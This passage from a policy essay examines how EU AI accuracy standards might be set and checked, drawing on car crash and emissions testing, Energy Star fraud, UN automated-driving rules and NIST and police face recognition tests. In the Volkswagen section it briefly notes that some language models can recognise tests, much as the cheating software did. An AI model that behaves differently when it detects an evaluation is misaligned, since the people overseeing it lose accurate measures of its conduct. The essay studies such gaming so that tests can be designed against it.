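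The Commission could write common specifications instead. In its February 2026 reply, it said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could help suppliers comply, but it would not change who has to assess them.

### A method or a test

A general standard can guide a supplier in choosing metrics. The supplier writes down what the system is for, which errors it can make, and whom each error would harm. The supplier then picks metrics that measure those errors, sets an acceptable level, tests on data that resemble real use, and records the reasons for these choices. The same procedure works for a skin cancer app and a program that ranks job applicants, and it does not go out of date when someone invents a better metric.

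The weakness of a method for choosing metrics is that two competing suppliers can follow it fully and still publish figures that buyers cannot compare. An inspector who doubts a figure also has no prescribed test to rerun, and has to persuade the supplier, or eventually a court, that the supplier's reasons for choosing its metric were bad.

A task-specific standard avoids this by fixing the metric and as many test conditions as possible. The closest published document is ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers test methods for classifiers. The rules AESIA takes from it are mostly about fair comparison. Suppliers should prepare the data identically for every model they compare, use the same test set, and keep test items out of the training data. They should also compare their system with a trivial one that always predicts the most common outcome, but this should not be the only comparison.

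This last rule helps to expose a poorly chosen metric. In the earlier screening example, a supplier would have to print its classifier's accuracy next to the dummy's higher accuracy, and any reader would then ask for a different metric. But the supplier would still decide which metric to use. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, existing technical standards do not prescribe which metric to use in a specific context, and they favour procedural guidance over advice on acceptable performance.

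Two more projects cover computer vision (prEN 18281) and language processing (ISO/IEC 23282). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards of this kind will give explicit guidance on the risks of particular uses or on the value judgements involved. There is good reason to share this doubt, because a task is much broader than a use. The same image classifier design can detect melanomas or damaged parcels. A committee could set one formula for calculating the share of cases missed, but it could hardly set the same acceptable share for both uses.

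| | Metric | Test conditions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Supplier chooses and declares | None fixed, though the Act separately requires suitable test data | An "appropriate" level |
| Commission's request | Supplier chooses, unless standards fix one "where justified" | Test methods "where applicable" | Defined levels "where justified" |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, as AESIA uses it | Supplier chooses | Rules on separating data and comparing models | None |
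| AESIA's guide | Supplier chooses, with a list to help | Advice and examples | Supplier sets it |

Article 43 lets a biometric supplier that applies a harmonised standard skip the notified body, however little the standard specifies. If the standard set out a detailed biometric test, the public would at least know what the supplier had measured. If it set out only a method for choosing tests, the supplier could choose the metric, the test data and the threshold, write a justification for each, and sell the system before any outsider had read the justifications. The EU seems to be writing a standard of this second kind, but the hope that standards can replace auditors depends on detailed tests.

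### Promoting employees by the guide

AESIA's non-binding guide illustrates how much a general method leaves the supplier to decide. In one invented example, a supplier's program ranks employees for promotion. The supplier chooses discounted cumulative gain as a metric and rejects two training approaches because they oversimplify the ranking and could exclude valid candidates. The supplier tests the program on separate datasets for different professional sectors and compares versions with a statistical test. After the sale, a display shows whether accuracy has left its defined range. The supplier documents all of this and gives its reasons.

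That is a conscientious supplier, and the metric is a reasonable one. Even so, the name of the metric settles less than one might expect. Discounted cumulative gain adds up points for the people on a ranked list and gives less weight to those further down:

DCG = Σ *g*(*r*ᵢ) / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *r*ᵢ is the suitability grade of the person in place *i*, and the function *g* turns grades into points. Two versions of *g* are common. One uses the grade itself as the points. The other uses 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, so top candidates count for far more. Suppose five employees have the grades 3, 2, 2, 0 and 0, and two programs rank them as follows.

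| | Grades, from first place to last | DCG, points = grade | DCG, points = 2^grade − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 4.64 | 9.45 |
| Program B | 2, 2, 3, 0, 0 | 4.76 | 8.39 |

Program B scores better on one version and program A on the other. Which program a company should buy depends on how many people it wants to promote. If it has one post to fill, program A finds the best candidate. If it has three, program B finds all three suitable people, whereas a company following program A would promote two employees with a grade of zero. The supplier of either program could truthfully report its "discounted cumulative gain" using the version that favours its own product.

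Someone also has to grade the employees. If the supplier takes its grades from past promotions, a program will score well by repeating the company's old decisions, including any unfair ones. If the supplier asks managers for new grades, the result depends on the managers' judgement. A standard could specify the function *g* in a sentence and require suppliers to report results for the number of posts a buyer has. Specifying what makes an employee deserve promotion seems much harder, which is presumably why the guide leaves it to the people involved.

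The guide's other example, a program that flags false complaints, shows the same freedom in choosing test data. The supplier collects equal numbers of complaints from every territory so that populous ones do not dominate. This is a fair way to test whether the program works everywhere, but a poor way to predict its overall error rate. Suppose the program judges 95% of complaints correctly in a large region that produces nine-tenths of them, and 75% in a small region that produces the rest. Its measured accuracy would be 85% with equal shares and 93% with the real mix. Both figures are useful, and a standard could easily require both.

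AESIA recommends that suppliers record such choices in a "model card", a summary of a model's purpose, test results and limits. It concedes that until someone standardises these cards, their accuracy and usefulness depend on the integrity of whoever writes them. The justifications that a general accuracy standard would require depend on the writer's integrity in the same way, at least until a market surveillance authority asks to see them.

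### Who should write the standard

The European Commission defends the role of private standards bodies mainly on grounds of expertise. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that translating law into technical specifications requires highly skilled technical experts and knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups because the rules would exclude anyone who supplies AI systems. The shared cost of a common test is another argument for leaving the work to a committee.

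The argument from expertise is strong for measurement but weaker for pass marks. Suppose two skin cancer apps examine the same people. The first misses 5 melanomas and raises 200 false alarms, while the second misses 10 and raises 100. The first app is better if a missed melanoma is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse if it is less. An engineer can calculate that threshold, but a machine learning specialist has no special authority on whether the true ratio is higher or lower. That is a matter for patients, doctors and those who pay for the biopsies. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, some people object to putting a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on one scale at all.

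EU standards committees usually avoid deciding how much harm is acceptable. When a committee writes only a general method, it decides little about acceptable harm, so its membership matters less to its legitimacy, but the supplier then makes the decision alone. If the committee sets a pass mark instead, it decides for the whole market. People who want detailed standards in place of auditors therefore have the most reason to care who sits on the committee.

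Outsiders have trouble finding out who the experts writing the AI standards work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to have consultants name their clients. In response, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

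That figure is only weak evidence against domination by industry, because a head count doesn't show who writes the drafts, and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. The complainant wanted to know this, but outsiders can't check because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under a code of conduct, participants are also not supposed to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes.

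Groups other than large companies have some influence. The EU pays for organisations of consumers, trade unions, environmentalists and small businesses to take part in standards work of all kinds, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body, ANEC. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, but a different working group handles accuracy. In 2023, Shrishak doubted that the Commission could check whether the public interest prevailed when some participants' business models might conflict with it. Grants to other participants only partly address this concern.

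### Secrecy, paywalls and the Ombudsman

In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC explained that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work, and that interested parties can comment on a finished draft through the national members during the public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. However, one issue of the newsletter, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

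Access to finished standards has a firmer legal basis. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. On that reading, it would have to disclose EN 18286 on request, but not a draft on accuracy or the minutes of the meeting about it. The Commission argued that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards through their national members.

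The Commission's distinction makes legal sense, because a draft gives nobody a presumption of compliance. It serves people who want to influence a pass mark less well, because they can read the standard for free only after the committee has settled the mark. The European Parliament and the member states can still object to a cited standard, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

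The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office published the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

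Suggestions do not bind CEN and CENELEC, and in its reply the Commission had treated their organisation and procedures as internal matters for private bodies. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports for OpenForum Europe that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. Parliament and the member states could write binding disclosure duties into it. Publishing affiliations would hardly delay the accuracy standard. Opening the drafts might delay it if many more comments came in, and could also reduce the sales that help to fund the standards bodies' work.

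## Cars and appliances: what happened when suppliers tested themselves to a detailed standard

The EU is still waiting for its accuracy standard, but carmakers and appliance manufacturers have followed precise written tests for decades. Their record gives some idea of how suppliers behave when a specification leaves them few choices.

### American cars: the supplier certifies, the regulator checks

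US car safety law comes close to replacing outside assessors with written standards. Federal standards set minimum performance for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. The manufacturer certifies that its cars comply and can then sell them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, does not approve or certify them.

The standards can be very exact. In one frontal crash test, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour. Sensors record the acceleration *a* of the dummy's head, in multiples of gravity, and engineers calculate the head injury criterion:

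HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ *a* dt ]^2.5 }

The integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and the engineers find the interval of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest result. For a dummy the size of an average man, that result may not exceed 700. The standard therefore fixes the metric, the test conditions and the pass mark.

Yet the manufacturer does not have to run this test. NHTSA (2020) restated its longstanding position that the procedures in the standards govern its own compliance tests. A manufacturer that takes reasonable care can certify a car on the basis of simulations or other engineering evidence. The specification therefore serves largely as advance notice of exactly how the regulator may test the car later.

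NHTSA has run compliance tests since 1968. It buys a sample of new vehicles on the open market and pays laboratories to test them, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially prepared car. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, NHTSA can require a recall if vehicles have a safety defect or do not meet the standards.

Recalls are a good deterrent because their cost grows with sales. In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer saves $20 per car by fitting a weaker part, and replacing it in a recall costs $200 per car. The manufacturer loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%, whether it sells ten thousand cars or a million.

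The credibility of a manufacturer's certificate depends on how competently the regulator checks compliance, and these checks get much less attention than the standards. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA had no documented standard procedures or training for reviewing its contractors' test reports, and had not implemented its guidance on compliance investigations. NHTSA agreed to all six of the office's recommendations.

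### European cars: approval before sale

In Europe, an authority has to approve a new car model before it can be sold. In this process, called type approval, the authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements (European Union, 2024). The authority, or a testing firm it has designated, tests representative vehicles or watches the manufacturer test them. The manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type. Other EU countries must accept the approval, so a manufacturer can choose which authority to apply to.

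The difference in road deaths between the US and the EU is weak evidence that approval before sale makes cars much safer. In 2023 about 12 in every 100,000 people died on American roads, compared with between 4 and 5 in the EU. But Americans drive much more, in larger vehicles and on different roads, and the two populations differ in how often they drink, speed and wear seat belts. These differences could easily account for the whole gap.

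Researchers at the University of Michigan and the Swedish centre SAFER removed some of these confounders by comparing the risk of serious injury once a crash had happened. Cars built to European rules did better than cars built to American rules in some types of crash and worse in others. This comparison can't isolate the effect of who certifies, because the two sets of standards also require different things of the car. Independent crash-test programmes also publish ratings in both markets, so American manufacturers aren't the only ones testing their cars. There is no good evidence here either way on whether self-certification makes cars less safe.

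### Volkswagen and the test that a car could recognise

An outside laboratory running the official emissions test would not have caught Volkswagen's lie, though the scandal is often described as showing that the company could not be trusted to test itself.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the study. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test cycle in a Californian government laboratory.

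In that cycle, a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to work out whether a test was under way. If so, it turned the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving it reduced them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. (Some language models can also recognise tests.)

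Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's models, the company finally admitted that it had programmed the cars to cheat. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

US emissions law, unlike US safety law, requires a government certificate before sale, and the EPA can repeat a manufacturer's tests. European authorities had also approved Volkswagen's diesels, so two systems with outside approval failed in the same way. The researchers found the problem because they were free to test outside the prescribed driving cycle.

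A fixed schedule of speeds makes results repeatable and lets buyers compare cars, but it also helped Volkswagen's software recognise when a car was being tested. This is a problem for the idea that suppliers can test themselves if the specification is detailed enough, because the more closely a public document fixes the test conditions, the easier they are to recognise.

### The gap between laboratory and road

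Carmakers could get flattering results without illegal software. The old European test cycle for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide lasted about 20 minutes and used gentle acceleration. Carmakers could choose favourable tyres, test a light version of the car and use generous tolerances, and much of this was legal.

ICCT compared official fuel consumption figures with ordinary drivers' fuel records and found that real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Over the same period, the official average for new cars in the EU fell 30%, from about 170 to 119 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Adjusted for the gap, the average fell only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

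The test presumably predicted real performance tolerably well when the gap was 8%. Its predictions got worse as manufacturers learned to design and prepare cars for it, and as tighter carbon dioxide targets gave them more reason to. A standard that predicts real performance well at first may therefore need replacing even if the technology hardly changes.

The EU introduced a new laboratory cycle for new models in September 2017. It lasts 30 minutes, covers about twice the distance of the old one, reaches higher speeds and gives carmakers less freedom in preparing the car. ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world figures for cars in Germany grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. The European Commission used data from the fuel meters that new cars must now carry, and found that petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than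 their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely because the laboratory test cannot measure how often owners charge their cars and assumed they did so more often than they do.

For nitrogen oxides, the EU also added a test on public roads with portable instruments. The route must include urban, rural and motorway driving, but traffic, weather and the exact course vary from trip to trip, which makes the test somewhat less repeatable than a laboratory test but harder to prepare for. To allow for this variation and for the lower accuracy of portable instruments, the EU at first let new diesel models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. It later reduced the factor to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. Roadside measurements of passing traffic have since found much lower emissions from diesels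 approved under the road test.

Europe also moved closer to the American system. Since 2020, EU countries have had to test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can do its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Energy Star: fake products and a real label

Energy Star, a voluntary US label for efficient products, had a simpler weakness. The EPA and the Department of Energy, which ran the programme together, had set efficiency criteria for about 60 product categories, but in most of them manufacturers reported their own figures. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tried to get the label for products that did not exist.

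The investigators set up four fictitious companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became official Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 products with invented data. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

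One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its efficiency figures passed an automated check, and EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. Another was an air cleaner whose picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. A computer monitor got approval within 30 minutes. When the investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list, an official emailed to ask whether the figure was right and accepted their word that it was.

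Only four of the 20 products needed verification by a third party, and the outcomes split sharply along that line.

| GAO's fake products | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third-party verification required (16) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Third-party verification required (4) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Four products are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show why a requirement for a third-party test only helps if someone confirms that the test took place. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan because officials contacted the institute that had supposedly tested it. It rejected a light bulb because the fake company had no certification from a designated laboratory. It approved the air cleaner because officials accepted an email instead of asking the laboratory about the safety standard.

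Some of the programme's application forms warned that false statements were a crime, but they cited the wrong part of the US legal code, and other forms had no warning. The EPA tested products on the market only in high-volume categories. Officials also relied on companies to test competitors' products, which sometimes works. Complaints from competitors about LG refrigerators led to an agreement on test methods in 2008 and later to an order to remove the label from some models.

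GAO showed that a fraudster could get the label, but it did not measure how many real manufacturers were lying. A few months earlier, the EPA's inspector general had arranged tests of 60 labelled products, and all but one met the requirements. If the sample was random, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even so, most established manufacturers seem to have reported honestly. Unlike GAO's fictitious companies, they had brands to protect and competitors with laboratories that could test their products.

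Appliances also performed differently in the laboratory than at home. GAO cited earlier findings that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests, and that federal test procedures had fallen behind the technology. Having independent laboratories run the same tests would not have solved this.

The agencies had already planned more testing before certification when GAO briefed them. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme revised its standards and certification process after the report. Since 2011, a manufacturer has been able to use the label only after an accredited laboratory has tested the product and a recognised certification body has approved it. The certification bodies also retest a share of labelled models each year. A manufacturer may still use its own laboratory if a certification body supervises it, but the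 certification body, rather than the manufacturer, now decides whether the product qualifies.

The reform surely made GAO's trick harder to repeat. Its effect on real products is difficult to estimate, because few of them seem to have failed before. The cost per unit depends on how many units a manufacturer sells. If certifying a model cost $5,000, a company selling 50,000 units would pay 10 cents for each, while one selling 200 would pay $25. Ten cents is a trivial price for a credible label on a popular refrigerator, but a small manufacturer of specialist equipment may choose to do without the label rather than pay $25 per unit.

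### Automated driving: why the UN did not write a driving test

Regulators of self-driving cars have had to decide how much of this to copy. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the forum held two votes on identical sets of requirements, because countries belong to two treaties. The first, a 1958 agreement, requires countries to accept approvals granted by the others. The second, a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, does not.

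The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country follows its own legal process. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country can adopt all or parts of the rules, or explain in writing why it cannot.

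The rules require an automated car to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes what the manufacturer must do to show this:

- run a safety management system, open to audit, from development until after deployment
- show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
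- submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough
- report serious incidents once the cars are in use, and equip each car to record safety data

Suppose a company claims that its car can cope with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. In its safety case, it would break this claim into smaller ones, such as that the sensors notice a partly hidden person in time and that the brakes then respond fast enough. It would support each with simulations, track tests and records from the road. An assessor could ask whether the simulated pedestrians move like real ones, or why there are no tests in the rain. Authorities can also run their own tests to check the company's claims.

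One of the drafting group's chairs described the rules as relying more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), which reproduces extracts from the forum's meetings. The EU had already taken a similar approach in its rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) explains that automated driving systems are so complex that performance tests need to be supplemented with the manufacturer's evidence that the system is safe in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life.

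Simple arithmetic supports this. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents' worth of deaths per 100 million miles, the rate that Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, a company would have to drive *n* miles without a death, where

*n* = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, and a significant software update could make the result obsolete. No regulator can require that much driving before sale. A set of track tests is feasible, but it covers only a few situations, and a manufacturer that knows them in advance can tune its software to them.

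Monitoring after sale can supply some of the missing miles. CTV News cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about eleven months. Those miles would be spread across several companies and many software versions, so they would not prove that any one system is safe. They would also be driven in real traffic, where passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and this is a strong reason to have somebody examine the safety case before the cars go on the road.

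### Can a manufacturer certify itself as a careful driver?

Rules of this kind are hard to fit into the American system of self-certification. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the UN rules but pointed out that US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can certify themselves. It objected that nobody had defined how to measure a competent and careful driver. It also objected to the requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", because some collisions are unavoidable even when the system works properly.

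The Alliance has an interest in keeping self-certification, but it is right about what self-certification needs. The head injury test gives a number, and a manufacturer that scores 650 knows it has passed. Proposed guidance to the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the human benchmark, and favours no single approach. The supplier therefore helps to choose the criterion others will judge it by, as with the EU's likely accuracy standard.

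Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests products, agrees that the comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. But it reaches a different conclusion about who should check, and proposes that NHTSA direct the evaluation itself or require independent experts to do it. It argues that if the United States adopts safety cases without independent assessment, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough for public roads.

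The Alliance doubts that outside experts would help much, because they may lack the technical capacity to assess automated driving across the full range of complex situations, and their reviews of a company's processes would still be subjective. Both points have some force. But a manufacturer judging its own safety case also relies on subjective judgement, and it has more to gain from a favourable answer. An assessor can also find gaps in the evidence, such as a lack of tests in the rain, without having the expertise to build a better car.

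The Alliance would prefer NHTSA to work with industry on measurable scenarios and pass marks. That could bring automated driving back within the traditional American system, at least for common situations such as braking for a pedestrian. China has moved further towards a detailed national standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, at a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. China published its mandatory standard in July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

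## Face recognition: one public laboratory tests everyone

Face recognition already has the kind of measurable test that American carmakers would like for automated driving. NIST, the US standards agency, tests suppliers' software on its own images and publishes the results. It sets the metrics, sells no face recognition software, and spreads the cost of one test over everyone who enters. The EU, by contrast, would let a biometric supplier check its own system if the supplier follows harmonised standards.

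### How NIST runs the test

The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) has no closing date. Developers adapt their software to NIST's public programming interface and test it with a validation package before submitting it, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains. NIST then runs the software on images the developers have not seen.

Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which uses the programme's former name, developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes the results under their names, so they cannot hide a poor score. In the main tests, NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four calendar months. One reason, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is to slow down developers who tune their software to the test data. A developer learns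 a little about the hidden images from each score, and one that could enter every day might keep whatever changes happened to raise its score. The other reason is the computing each run takes.

NIST does not appear to charge an entry fee, so a developer's main expense is its engineers' time. The expensive part of such a test is collecting the images, because someone has to obtain millions of faces and know which belong to the same person. Once the collection exists, testing one more entrant costs little beyond computing time. US taxpayers pay for the collection and the computing, though their police and border agencies also buy the products. Entry is voluntary, but in many public and private contracts the buyer expects or requires a NIST result.

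IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in most scenarios in the August 2026 identification results, including a search of police photographs of 12 million people. It also cut its errors on visa and border images by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. That is a large improvement, but the percentage doesn't show how many errors remain, since a fall from 10% to 6% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.06% are both 40% cuts. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the leaders in the test that compares one face with another were much the same in March 2026 as in January, apart from a strong new entry from the American company ROC.

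Suppliers still choose which results to quote. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the top American vendor and, in another category, as the second-best Western one. Buyers can look up vendors from elsewhere in NIST's tables, a comparison that a supplier's brochure usually doesn't allow.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Face recognition software compares two images and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold *T*, the software declares a match. It can make two kinds of error:

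False match rate = pairs of different people scoring *T* or more / all pairs of different people

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below *T* / all pairs of the same person

A higher threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, so neither rate means much without the other. To compare programs, NIST sets each one's threshold so that they all have the same false match rate, then reports how often each fails to match two images of the same person. ROC's figures, for example, are false non-match rates at one false match per million comparisons. The thresholds differ between programs because each program has its own scale, and a threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one and lax in another.

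Police usually search for a face in a database, which means comparing it with many others. For these searches, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. This rate depends on the size of the database as well as the threshold.

### What ISO/IEC 19795 leaves open

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, covers how to plan a test, calculate error rates and report them. Its second part covers technology evaluations, which run stored images through the software, and scenario evaluations, which imitate real use. The standard gives testers a common vocabulary and method, but the choice of images, the threshold and the acceptable error rate depend on the purpose of the test.

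The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, followed this standard when it tested police systems, but it had to write its own criteria for whether a system treats demographic groups fairly. Under the criteria in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a system passes if there is no difference between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it is too small to matter in use.

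The middle criterion makes a small test easier to pass, because the fewer people a tester recruits, the larger a difference has to be before it becomes significant. NPL recruited about 400 people partly to avoid this problem. A supplier that tested its own system by the same criteria would have a reason to recruit fewer.

### A watch list of 10,000 faces

One false match per million comparisons sounds negligible. But suppose the police point a camera at a street and compare every passer-by with a watch list of 10,000 people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off a false alert is

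1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If 50,000 people walk past, about 500 of them will set off a false alert. If 20 people on the list also walk past and the system recognises 18, fewer than 4 in 100 alerts will be right.

Treating false matches as independent is a simplification, because some faces resemble many others. The expected number of false matches would still be 500, but they would fall on fewer people, some of whom the system would flag repeatedly. At one of NPL's stricter thresholds, the only two false alerts came from the same volunteer.

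Police can avoid most of the 500 false alerts by raising the threshold. At the setting used for its main results, NPL estimated about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by for a list of 10,000, or about eight among 50,000. About two in three alerts would then be right. That setting allows roughly one false match per 60 million comparisons, which is far stricter than one in a million. A false non-match rate measured at one in a million therefore understates how often the software would miss people at a threshold usable on a busy street.

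### Volunteers in Oxford Street and Cardiff

According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, was good, and they asked NPL to find out how it performed in use.

NPL recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, along with some police cadets. In July and August 2022 the volunteers walked past the cameras during five real police operations, four in London and one in Cardiff. They scanned a badge after each walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when. NPL later replayed the video against a list of about 178,000 custody photographs and could add the volunteers' photographs to the list. It used a long list because false alerts are rare, and then scaled the results down to lists of realistic size.

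At the default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of volunteers who were on the list. The rate was 94% in Cardiff but 83% on the most crowded day in Oxford Street. On that day the system recognised 91% of people taller than 170 centimetres and 77% of shorter people, presumably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. A test on one still face at a time cannot reveal this kind of weakness.

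The Cardiff figure of 94% is what the system could have achieved that afternoon with better settings, and the live system would have done worse. The cameras failed in the heat, and the police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. Recognition was much worse until NPL changed the software's settings and ran the video again.

NPL's test conditions were favourable in other ways. It photographed the volunteers within a day or two of filming them, whereas a police photograph may be years old, and it asked them not to look down at their phones. It also tested searches with still photographs, and the right person came first every time. But its staff had generally retaken blurred pictures, and Mansfield warned that worse images might give worse results.

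The system recognised 86% of Black volunteers, 89% of white volunteers and 91% of Asian volunteers, and NPL did not find these differences significant. The rate was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (*p* = 0.051). At a threshold of 0.56, false alerts disproportionately affected Black people, who made up 22 of the 33 volunteers affected, while three were white. NPL therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher, where it found no significant imbalance.

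That last finding rests on too few people to show that the problem has gone away. At 0.6, with the settings used for the main results, seven volunteers set off false alerts. None of them was white, although white people made 45% of the walks. If everyone had been equally at risk, the chance of this would have been about 0.55⁷, or 1.5%. This calculation proves little, because it is easy to find a striking pattern after seeing the data.

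South Wales Police decided to resume live face recognition, which it had paused over concerns about discrimination, according to LBC's *Police hail improved accuracy of facial recognition tech as campaigners urge ban*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the same results confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could choose to reduce. Both readings are fair because the outcome depends on a setting that the police control.

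### The national database and its threshold

That setting became central to a dispute over a different system. British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused most of the photographs from 2022 and searched for each face among about 180,000 images. The table's second column gives the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned a wrong person when the right one was absent.

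| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

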